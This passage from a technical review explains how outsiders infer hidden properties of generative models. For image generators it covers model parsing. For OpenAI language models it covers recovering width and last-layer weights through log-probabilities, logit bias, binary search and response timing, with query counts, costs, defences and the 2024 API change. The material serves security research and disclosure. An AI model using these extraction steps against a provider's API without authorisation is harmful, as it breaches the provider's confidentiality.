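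Part of the improvement comes from the first network, which keeps the picture at full resolution. When Guo and colleagues kept this network but replaced the graph with ordinary layers, the F1 score for losses on the 140 generators was 0.825, compared with 0.846 for the full method. The graph barely reduced the error for depth, from 0.149 to 0.147. The deepest model in this collection has 717 layers, so that error would correspond to roughly 100 layers.

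The graph may also do harm when a developer combines settings in an unusual way, since it pushes the predictions towards common combinations.

### Recognising a family of generators

A parser might do well without detecting any individual setting, by recognising that a picture came from a certain family of generators and giving that family's usual settings. Holding out a generator prevents this only if you also hold out its close relatives.

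Many of the generators that Asnani and colleagues held out for testing are similar to ones in the training data. Of the 48 held-out generators, 22 have the same 15 architecture labels as at least one generator used to train the parser, and 40 have the same ten loss labels. For example, one test set included FactorVAE, while the training data included β-TCVAE, another autoencoder with the same 25 labels. A parser could therefore get a perfect score on FactorVAE by predicting β-TCVAE's labels.

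Without the clusters, the F1 score for losses drops to 0.687, below the constant rule's 0.751. This also suggests that much of the parser's success depends on placing a generator in the right group. The shuffled-label test cannot confirm this or rule it out, because shuffling breaks both the link between a family and its settings and any link between a setting and the picture.

The collection would allow a better test. Ten of its GANs have identical architecture labels but eight different combinations of losses. If a parser trained on the others could identify each one's losses, it could not be inferring them from the architecture. Neither group reports this comparison.

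The parser might also rely on the subject of the pictures, since generators of faces may share settings that generators of digits do not. Asnani and colleagues tested this by training the parser on generators of one kind of subject and applying it to generators of another. On non-face generators, its F1 score for losses was 0.858 after training on face generators and 0.864 after training on non-face generators. On face generators, it was 0.759 after training on non-face generators and 0.788 after training on face generators. The predictions therefore do not depend heavily on the subject, although each test covered only a few generators and the group reports no constant-rule score for them.

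The held-out tests show that a parser can make useful predictions about a generator whose pictures it has never seen, at least if it has seen similar generators. They leave open whether it can infer the losses used to train a generator with a new combination of settings, which is part of the wider problem of unseen training recipes.

### Diffusion models

Asnani and colleagues also tested seven diffusion models, holding out three at a time and training on the other four and the older generators. The F1 score was 0.724 for losses and 0.787 for architecture categories, compared with 0.619 and 0.664 for shuffled labels. They do not report the constant rule's score on this test. All seven models have the same values for the six architecture categories, so a parser that recognised a diffusion model and repeated those values would have made no mistakes in those categories.

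Guo and colleagues give no average for diffusion models alone. They suggest that their score for architecture categories was higher on the 140 generators than on the 116 because diffusion models have similar architectures, which makes them easier to predict, another example of the family effect.

Diffusion models also tend to have similar losses. In standard diffusion training, developers add noise to a picture and train the network to predict that noise. Guo and colleagues label most diffusion models, including all three versions of Stable Diffusion in their collection, with MSE as the only loss, so predicting MSE for such a model reveals almost nothing beyond the fact that it is a diffusion model. Their test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was even easier. Version 2.1 has the same labels for all 37 hyperparameters, and it was presumably in the training data because it is not in any test set.

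The labels are uncertain. Asnani and colleagues list MSE and MMD for Stable Diffusion, and MSE, MMD and cross-entropy for another diffusion model, GLIDE. Guo and colleagues list only MSE for both. The earlier labels also treat DDIM as a generator with its own training losses, whereas *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) describes it as a sampler, a procedure the user can select when generating a picture. If the labels are wrong, the parser learns the wrong associations, and the test counts some correct predictions as errors.

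### More pictures, compression and resizing

Using more pictures from the same generator improves predictions of some properties. Asnani and colleagues combined the predictions from different pictures by averaging the numbers and taking a majority vote on the categories and losses. With ten face pictures instead of one, the error in the architecture numbers fell from 0.215 to 0.151, and further pictures made little difference. The F1 score for losses hardly changed, from 0.798 with one picture to 0.808 with 500. The mistakes about losses therefore seem to come from how the parser analyzes a generator, since random variation between pictures would largely average out.

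Neither group reports a test of model parsing on compressed or resized pictures. This is a serious gap for a forensic method, because websites often compress and resize uploaded pictures. The fingerprint consists of faint, fine detail, which compression tends to remove. Guo and colleagues avoid shrinking the picture inside their network because this can destroy the traces. Shrinking it beforehand would probably cause similar damage.

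### Current text-to-image systems

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no method that recovers the training settings of a current text-to-image system from its pictures. Recent research on "reverse engineering" these systems mostly tries to recover the inputs that produced a picture, which are not part of the training recipe. In *Reverse Prompt* (2025), the "recipe" is a text prompt that would produce a similar picture. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) recovers both the prompt and the initial noise, because the prompt alone does not reliably reproduce the picture.

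*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) comes closer to showing how a model was trained, because it tests whether a particular picture was in the pretraining data. It does not reveal the losses or optimisation settings.

Extending model parsing to these systems would also require accounting for the user's choice of sampler, which an investigator with only the picture usually does not know. A parser would need training pictures from the same model made with many different samplers, so that it did not misclassify a change of sampler as a change in the training recipe.

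## Recovering the hidden width of OpenAI's models in 2024

In March 2024 two research groups independently showed how to measure the hidden width of OpenAI's language models through the company's public API. Carlini and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, treated the leak as a security vulnerability, while Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, saw it as a way for customers to hold providers to account. Both groups used linear algebra that applies to almost every language model, and neither needed reference models. OpenAI confirmed that Carlini and colleagues' measurements were correct.

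### Why the logits reveal the width

The logits, z = W · g(p), are the sum of the h columns of W, each multiplied by one entry of the hidden vector g(p). The columns are the same for every prompt, and only the hidden vector changes. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 therefore produces 100,000 logits for each prompt, but 4,096 numbers determine them all.

The table shows a toy model with five tokens and a width of two.

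| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lyon | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| the | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider who obtains the logits sees only the last three columns. In every row, the third answer is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two answers, because the model has only two columns to mix.

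The rank of a set of answers is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is two, the same as the width. In general, if the attacker places n answers side by side in a matrix Q, then

Q = W · H

where H contains the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed h. It equals h if W has h independent columns and the prompts produce h independent hidden vectors. An attacker who sends one random prompt after another will see the rank rise by one each time until it reaches h and stops.

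Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of Q, which measure how far the answers extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. For the toy model they are 10.95, 5.48 and 0. If the last logit of prompt 3 were 4.01 instead of 4, the third singular value would be about 0.0025. Counting non-zero values would then give a width of three, but the steep drop after the second value still shows that the width is two. Carlini and colleagues estimate the width by finding where the ratio between consecutive singular values is largest.

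An attacker can measure the width from the logits of any set of more than h tokens, because these normally have the same rank as the logits for the whole vocabulary. This makes measuring the width much cheaper than recovering W.

Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models. For five, the estimate was within one of the true width. It gave 1,599 for GPT-2 XL, whose width is 1,600, and the correct 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which it gave 757 instead of 768. The group inspected this model's hidden vectors and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen had very small singular values. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be fewer than the number in its design.

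### Rebuilding the logits with a logit bias

In early 2024 OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a logit bias of up to 100 to as many as 300 tokens. An attacker could combine the two to reconstruct every token's logit, up to an unknown constant added to all of them.

The attacker first finds the most likely token for a prompt and uses it as a reference, R. Adding a large bias B to four other tokens lifts them into the top five alongside R. Each returned log-probability y is a logit, plus any bias, minus the same constant. Subtracting one from another removes the constant:

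zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Suppose B is 20 and the API returns −1 for token i and −13 for R. The logit of token i minus that of R is then −1 + 13 − 20 = −8. Each query measures four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Both groups also derived a formula that recovers all five tokens per query without a reference. It works badly in practice because a large bias makes the five returned probabilities add up to almost 1, and the formula depends on the tiny remainder, which is lost to rounding.

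Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries they needed by making the model repeat one token, x. They gave x the largest bias and gave four other tokens a slightly smaller one. The model then kept writing x, and the API returned the top five tokens at every position. Each position follows a different text (the prompt, the prompt plus x, the prompt plus two x's), so a single query measured four logits for each of many prompts.

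Another difficulty for Finlayson's group was that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same query. The answers seemed to come at random from a few slightly different sets of probabilities, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The group left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their log-probabilities to identify which set each answer came from. As a result, each query could cover only three new tokens. With four possible sets, the group estimated that recovering one full list of logits would take about 133,000 queries.

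Because of the low rank, later lists take far fewer queries. In the toy model, someone who has the full answers to prompts 1 and 2 needs only the first two logits for prompt 3. From those values, 3 and −1, they can work out that the third answer is twice the first minus the second, and then calculate the other three logits. For a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a new list from 20,000 to about 800.

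### Recovering logits from one log-probability or none

Carlini and colleagues also considered a much stricter API, which returns only the log-probability of the most likely token and allows only a bias of −1 or 0. This bias cannot raise a token's logit to make it the most likely, but lowering one token's logit makes all the other tokens slightly more likely, and the size of this change reveals the lowered token's probability.

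Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.60 and token t has 0.10. A bias of −1 multiplies the weight of t by 1/e, or about 0.368, so it falls from 0.10 to 0.0368. The weights now add up to 0.9368, and the top token's probability rises to 0.60 / 0.9368 = 0.6405. The attacker sees only the two values for the top token and calculates

p = (0.60 / 0.6405 − 1) / (1/e − 1) = (−0.0632) / (−0.6321) = 0.10

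If the attacker had only the rounded value 0.64, the result would be 0.099. This small error becomes serious for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top probability by less than one part in a million. The API must return many digits for the attacker to measure that change.

Without log-probabilities, the attacker can still use the bias. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The attacker raises the bias on another token until the model outputs that one instead, and the bias required equals the gap between the two logits. A binary search finds this bias by halving the range with each query. More efficient versions adjust the biases on many tokens in the same query.

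The table compares the methods by their precision and the number of queries they need for each logit.

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five log-probabilities | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| One log-probability | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
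| Token only | Best method for many tokens | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Hiding the log-probabilities therefore means the best attack needs about 15 times as many queries, and its result is five bits less precise. Each answer carries little information when the attacker sees only tokens, and the group calculated that their best method for this case is within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum number of queries.

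Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering enough full lists to span all possible answers of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. They based the second figure on about eight queries per token, but a binary search at the precision they specify takes about 27, which would raise the price to roughly $54,000.

### The widths of five OpenAI models

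With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Measured width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

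OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The attack was cheap but took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for each of the gpt-3.5 models. The group published the first three widths because OpenAI had since retired those models, and withheld the other two at the company's request.

For ada and babbage, the group also recovered the last matrix, W, up to an unknown h × h transformation, G. The calculation that produces the singular values also produces a matrix equal to W · G. To check the result, the group chose the G that gave the best match with the real weights, then measured the remaining difference. The typical error per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a random matrix would have had an error of about 0.02 on the open models.

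This reveals a lot about one layer. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, W has 131 million entries and G has only 17 million. An attacker would learn how the tokens' rows relate through addition and scaling, but not the coordinate system the rest of the model uses.

The same outputs also revealed which type of normalisation some models used. Most language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last matrix, usually with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. It then usually adds a fixed vector, which restores that dimension in the answers. If the attacker subtracts the average answer from every answer, the fixed vector disappears, and the rank falls from h to h − 1 with LayerNorm but stays at h with RMSNorm. This test correctly distinguished open models of both kinds and showed that ada and babbage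 used LayerNorm. The group thought of the test after they had deleted the gpt-3.5 data.

### The estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from the model's 0125 version. The singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which the group took as an upper limit. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs add spurious dimensions. About 500 corrupted lists would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

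This guess is much weaker than the measurement. The widths of babbage-002 (confirmed as 1,536), GPT-2 XL and two of the four LLaMA models are not powers of two. The measured range also includes 4,608, which, like 1,536, is a multiple of 512, and the data would fit that width with hardly any corrupted outputs. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed either the guessed width or 4,608, and the widths it confirmed to the other group were for different versions.

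Even an exact width is a poor guide to a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, and they think gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses a similar number for each token. But a standard dense transformer of width h has roughly 12h² weights per layer, or 200 million at this width, so 32 layers contain 6.4 billion and 64 layers contain twice as many. The wider of two models is not always the larger. GPT-2 XL has slightly more parameters than Pythia-1.4B, about 1.5 billion, but its width is 1,600 and Pythia's is 2,048.

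In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count could be many times the number used for each token, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. Training compute is still harder to infer, because it depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of active parameters, and the number of training tokens can't be inferred from the width.

### Telling one kind of update from another

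Finlayson and colleagues' proposal for detecting changes to a model comes closest to recovering information about training. It uses the model's image, their term for the set of all logit lists that W can produce. In the toy example, the image is a plane within a five-dimensional space. The answers to prompts 1 and 2 define this plane, and any later answer from the same model must lie on it. The list (3, −1, 2, 5, 4) lies on the plane, but the list (3, −1, 2, 5, 6) is 1.22 away from it, so another model must have produced the second list.

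The group tested this on Pythia-70M, whose developers released many checkpoints, or copies saved during training. An output from step 120,000 lay in the image of that checkpoint but not in the images of the checkpoints before and after it, so even a short stretch of training had changed W enough to detect.

This suggests a way to tell what a provider has done when its model starts to answer differently.

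| Change in the logits | Change in the image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No update |
| Yes | No | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Yes | Yes, in a few directions | A LoRA update to W |
| Yes | Yes, in many directions | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. It adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, AB, which can change W in only r directions, where r is small. Suppose an auditor puts outputs from before and after such an update into one matrix. Its rank would be at most h + r, where h is the model's width, because the columns of W and W + AB together span at most that many dimensions. After full fine-tuning, the rank could reach 2h. With a width of 4,096 and r = 16, these limits are 4,112 and 8,192. In practice, some changes might be too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

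Finlayson and colleagues left detecting LoRA updates to future work and did not try the scheme on a real update to a commercial model. Their experiment supports only the claim that checkpoints have different images. The table's explanations also overlap. If developers apply LoRA only to the inner layers, the image stays the same and the update looks like a new hidden prompt. Replacing the whole model would look like full fine-tuning unless the width also changed.

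At best, the auditor learns which part of the model the provider changed. The image does not reveal the fine-tuning data, the learning rate or the number of training steps. The auditor also needs enough full outputs collected before the update, because the provider may no longer offer the old version.

### Defences and the API change of March 2024

Carlini's group had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December and gave them the customary 90 days to respond. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

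OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reports that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. This user had used large biases to get log-probabilities for a chosen set of tokens and could no longer do so. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the change happened around March 4, and the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five.

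The change blocked the cheap attacks but not the ones that use only the chosen token. Carlini and colleagues estimate that separating the two options makes their attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the cost could fall again once someone recovered and published a model's image, because others could then reconstruct full outputs from far fewer queries. Removing the logit bias altogether would stop both kinds of attack, and companies such as Anthropic, which had never offered it, were not vulnerable. But customers rely on the bias, for example to control the format of answers, and later researchers found ways to estimate the width without it.

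The groups discuss several other defences:

- A provider could replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses.
- A provider could add noise to the logits, which would also make them less useful to honest customers.
- A provider could limit the number of biased queries per prompt. It would have to set the limit without regard to the model's width, since otherwise the limit itself would reveal the width.
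- A developer could build a model whose last layer does not restrict the logits to h dimensions, but this would mean training a new model.

Storing the weights at lower precision does not hide a model's width. When Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA-7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, the attack found the same width with the same number of queries.

A provider could also deliberately make the measured width wrong. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, weak enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The singular values then indicated a false width of 1,024. An outsider who measures a commercial model's width therefore assumes that the provider has not done this.

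Log-probabilities can reveal other details without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format in which a model computes its logits. Each format can represent only certain values, and the 20 log-probabilities from one call are logits shifted by the same constant. The group searched for a shift that turned all 20 into values that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. These are the formats OpenAI used to run the models, and it may have trained them at a different precision.

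### A flaw or a form of transparency

The two groups largely agree that the immediate harm is small. Carlini and colleagues see no practical consequence of learning the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. The groups disagree about what providers should do.

Carlini and colleagues consider it most important that someone recovered precise information about a deployed model at all. Knowing one layer makes the model slightly less of a black box and might help with later attacks. On this view, it makes sense to close the leak before anyone extends it.

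Finlayson and colleagues regard the leak as a feature. Customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed a model without telling them. The developers of an open model could also check whether a company was selling it in breach of its licence, even if the company had added a hidden prompt. However, the company could evade this second check with a little fine-tuning, which changes the model's image. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers do not need to change their APIs.

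The case for transparency has better evidence, since the test on Pythia's checkpoints worked, while the more serious attacks remain hypothetical. But a provider cannot easily offer this benefit to auditors alone, because anyone who can collect the outputs needed to recognise a model can also calculate its width and use its image to produce convincing fakes.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, uses a second restriction on a model's outputs that makes them harder to fake. Carlini and colleagues had described this restriction in an appendix. Normalisation gives every hidden vector the same length, apart from small corrections, so the vectors lie on a sphere. W and the model's final scaling stretch and rotate this sphere into a multidimensional ellipse. With a width of two, the sphere is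 a circle and the outputs lie on an ordinary ellipse within the plane. A fake that lies on the plane would almost certainly miss the ellipse.

The group tested outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The outputs were always closest to the correct model's ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

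To recover the ellipse of a model with width h, a forger would need about h²/2 outputs, compared with h for the plane. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that these outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, using their upper limit of 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width. The forger would then have to fit the ellipse to the outputs, which takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. The group did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. By extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking such figures too literally, and a faster method may exist.

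One proposal is for providers to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a customer claimed that a model had produced a harmful answer and the provider denied it, the third party could check the recorded log-probabilities against the ellipse. This would help only if the API returned log-probabilities. A provider could also erase the signature by altering its outputs.

### Recovering weights beyond the last layer

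The method depends on the model's last step being linear. Carlini and colleagues write that even one non-linear step prevents the method from reaching the next layer, and they doubt that any direct extension could steal a complete model.

Cryptographers and theorists have tried to recover inner layers by other means. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Their model has a single attention head, or set of attention weights. It takes a sequence of vectors with d entries each and returns one number. Its unknown weights are a vector v and a d × d matrix M.

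The attack resembles the one that Tramèr and colleagues used on logistic regression. If the attacker sends a single vector x, there is nothing else to attend to, and the model returns x · v. Sending d such vectors reveals v. The attacker then sends pairs of vectors, (u + eⱼ, eⱼ), where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The output is

vⱼ + σ(u · mⱼ) × (u · v)

where mⱼ is column j of M and σ is the logistic function. Only u · mⱼ is unknown. The attacker inverts the logistic function to obtain one linear equation, and d different choices of u give the whole column. Recovering the complete model takes d² + d queries, which is 72 for d = 8 and nearly 17 million for d = 4,096.

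In a model with several attention heads, different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, for example when two heads are swapped. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, therefore aim to recover one standard representative of all the equivalent sets of weights. They recovered the weights of a test model with six heads and vectors of only eight entries to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹ (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶). Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended related attacks to networks with smooth activation functions, which earlier methods could not handle. They conclude that neither the smoothness of these functions nor keeping them secret gives effective protection.

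These attacks are still far from working on a commercial language model. Babbage's hidden vectors have 256 times as many dimensions as the vectors in the multi-head test, and the attacker in these studies can input any vectors rather than only tokens. The basic single-head attack also assumes exact outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that it tolerates small errors, but only under extra conditions on the weights. The best reconstruction of logits from OpenAI's API in 2024 was accurate to about 23 bits.

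## Estimating width and depth after the API restrictions

In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, an attack that estimates a language model's hidden width, depth and parameter count without using a logit bias. The attacker needs only the log-probability of each generated token, control of the temperature and a way to time the response. They tested it on 32 open models running on their own servers. The estimated width was off by 23% on average, and for models with more than 3 billion parameters the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%.

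Ellis and colleagues chose these conditions because they consider them typical of commercial APIs, but services vary. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested log-probabilities from 710 endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) through the gateway OpenRouter. Only 164 (23%) returned any, with between 5 and 20 at each position. NightVision could not measure a model's width through the other 77%. Where an API returns a list, the extra log-probabilities would help only a little, because the top 20 tokens after a given prompt are nearly the same every time and the attack needs thousands of different ones.

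### Common-set prompting

Because logits have low rank, an attacker can find the width from a table of log-probabilities with one row per prompt and one column per token. The table must have no gaps and must have more rows and columns than the width. Without a logit bias to fill the table, the attacker sees only the tokens the model outputs, which are mostly a few high-probability tokens that differ from prompt to prompt.

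Common-set prompting starts by finding prompts after which the model gives many tokens a similar probability. Each prompt consists of five random Unicode characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji. These strings have this effect because the model has probably never seen them. The attacker tries many strings, changes one character at a time in the best one, and keeps the 20,000 prompts for which the top token has the lowest probability.

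A temperature of 2 spreads the probability further. For one good prompt, raising the temperature reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%. For a poor prompt, it fell from 95% to 34%, so temperature cannot make up for a badly chosen prompt.

The attacker then requests up to a million one-token answers to each prompt and enters the log-probabilities in the table. A cell stays empty if the model never returned that token after that prompt. The attacker removes the gaps by repeatedly deleting whichever row or column has the largest share of empty cells. In this small example, a tick marks a token that the model returned at least once.

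| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Prompt 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Prompt 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prompt 4 | | ✓ | | | |

Prompt 4 has four empty cells out of five, so the attacker deletes it first. Token D is then missing for two of the three remaining prompts, and token C for one. Deleting both columns leaves a complete table of three prompts and three tokens, and these three tokens are the common set.

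The number of answers needed is large because a token must appear after almost every prompt. If all V tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, a given token would fail to appear in N answers with probability (1 − 1/V)ᴺ. With m prompts, the expected number of tokens that appear after every prompt is

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ)ᵐ

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, 700,000 answers per prompt would almost certainly leave no token that appears in the answers to every prompt. About 874,000 answers per prompt would give 4,096 such tokens, and a million would give about 40,000. Real outputs are less evenly distributed, so more answers would be needed, though deleting the most difficult prompts would reduce the number.

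### Reading the width from a smooth curve

The constant that separates log-probabilities from logits adds at most one dimension, so the rank of the finished table is at most h + 1, where h is the width. Rounding adds noise in every other direction, and the test models used BF16, which keeps only about three significant digits.

In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, the singular values dropped sharply at the true width. NightVision uses the squares of the singular values, called eigenvalues, and these shrink gradually. It therefore applies the arctangent function, which squeezes all the large eigenvalues to nearly the same level and makes the start of the decline easier to locate. It uses the slope of the resulting curve to find a range that should contain the width, then chooses the point in that range where the curve bends down most sharply and rounds it up to the next multiple of 128.

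For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the chosen point was very close to the true width. Rounding up to a multiple of 128 then corrects small errors, since any raw estimate from 3,969 to 4,096 becomes 4,096. This works only if the developer chose a width that is a multiple of 128. The smallest test model has a width of 576, so even a perfect raw estimate would be rounded up to 640.

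### Accuracy of the width estimates

Ellis and colleagues developed the method on seven models and then tested it on 32 others with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was exactly right for 4 of the 32 and within 10% for 12. The largest errors, from 49% to 64%, were on dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

Eleven of the 32 models have a width of 2,048, and guessing that width every time would give an average error of 41%. NightVision's average error is clearly lower, at 23%, so it does extract information about width, although the constant guess would be exactly right more often.

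For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that these models reveal their width sooner because each token passes through only a few experts. But every mixture-of-experts model in the test has a width of 2,048 or less, and narrower models need a smaller common set, so the test cannot fully separate the two explanations.

The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096. With a million answers per prompt, it gave a range of 1,655 to 3,077. Any estimate from that range would be at least 22% too low, even after rounding. The group says they had not collected enough answers for the bend at 4,096 to appear.

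Vocabulary size may be part of the reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens, so by the formula above it would need about 1.1 million answers per prompt even if all tokens were equally likely. OLMo-3 7B, with 100,352 tokens, would need about 880,000. Vocabulary size cannot be the whole explanation, because Granite models also had some of the worst errors and most of them have only about 49,000 tokens.

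The attacker gets no warning of such a failure, because the curve still has a bend. The attacker could collect more answers and see whether the estimate rises, but this adds to the cost of an already expensive attack.

### Using response time to estimate depth

A network computes its layers one after another, so deeper networks usually take longer to run. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) used this to infer the depth of image classifiers from their total running time. It then used the depth in an automated search for a substitute network, whose accuracy came within 5% of the target's.

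A language model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, a stage called prefill. It then produces the remaining tokens one at a time, which is called decoding. NightVision's attacker sends a long prompt and asks for a single token, so most of the measured time is prefill.

In each layer, the attention step compares every token in the prompt with the tokens before it, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the work. Ellis and colleagues model the time T as

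T ≈ c · L · ℓ² · h + t₀

where L is the depth, ℓ is the prompt length in tokens and h is the width. The constant c depends mainly on the hardware and software, and t₀ is a fixed delay. The attacker finds both constants by timing reference models of known design.

Suppose a reference model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and lengthening the prompt from 20,000 to 30,000 tokens adds 1.6 seconds. The same change adds 1.125 seconds for the target, whose estimated width is 2,560. The fixed delay cancels out, which gives

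L = 32 × (1.125 / 1.6) × (4,096 / 2,560) = 36

If the attacker had wrongly estimated the width as 2,048, they would have calculated a depth of 45 layers. Underestimating the width therefore makes the depth estimate too high.

The formula applies only to long prompts, because other calculations in each layer grow with ℓ · h² and take most of the time when the prompt is short. By the group's rule, attention begins to take most of the time at about 14,600 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model. That model accepts only about 4,000 tokens, and its depth estimate was one of the worst. The rule also uses the size of the model's feed-forward layers, which an attacker would have to guess.

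### From depth to parameter count

To calculate the parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the target has the same kind of layers as Meta's Llama models. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, and ignoring a few small terms, the formula becomes

P ≈ 2Vh + 13Lh²

The first term covers the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits, and the second covers the layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two terms are 1.05 billion and 6.98 billion parameters, which add up to the correct total of 8.03 billion.

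For other designs, the result can be badly wrong. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. Even with these true values, the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion. Timing cannot easily correct this error, because experts that a token does not use add little computing time.

In their tests, the group looked up each model's layer proportions where they were available and used Llama's otherwise. An attacker facing a secret model could not look these up, so the reported errors may be too low. The group also assumed that the attacker knew the exact vocabulary size, but found that this made little difference.

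### Accuracy of the depth and parameter estimates

The timing stage worked fairly well for some models. Its errors in depth and parameter count were about 16% and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 20% and 18% for OLMo-3 7B. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%, probably because prefill no longer accounted for most of the response time.

Ellis and colleagues also plot the average error of the complete attack on larger models against the number of tokens used. At 800 billion tokens, the errors are about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The width error is higher than the overall 23% because these averages leave out the small models, whose widths are easier to recover. The width error affects the parameter count because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. A width 40% too small makes the count for each layer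 64% too small, even if the depth is correct.

A separate chart of the timing stage, which assumes that the attacker knows the true width, shows average errors of about 50% for both depth and parameter count in models above 3 billion parameters. This is close to the overall figure of 53%. However, the accompanying text describes the depth estimates as based on the estimated width, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from timing alone. Oddly, the depth error is smaller in the complete attack, at 25%. The two averages may cover different models, and an underestimated width could offset a timing error in the other direction.

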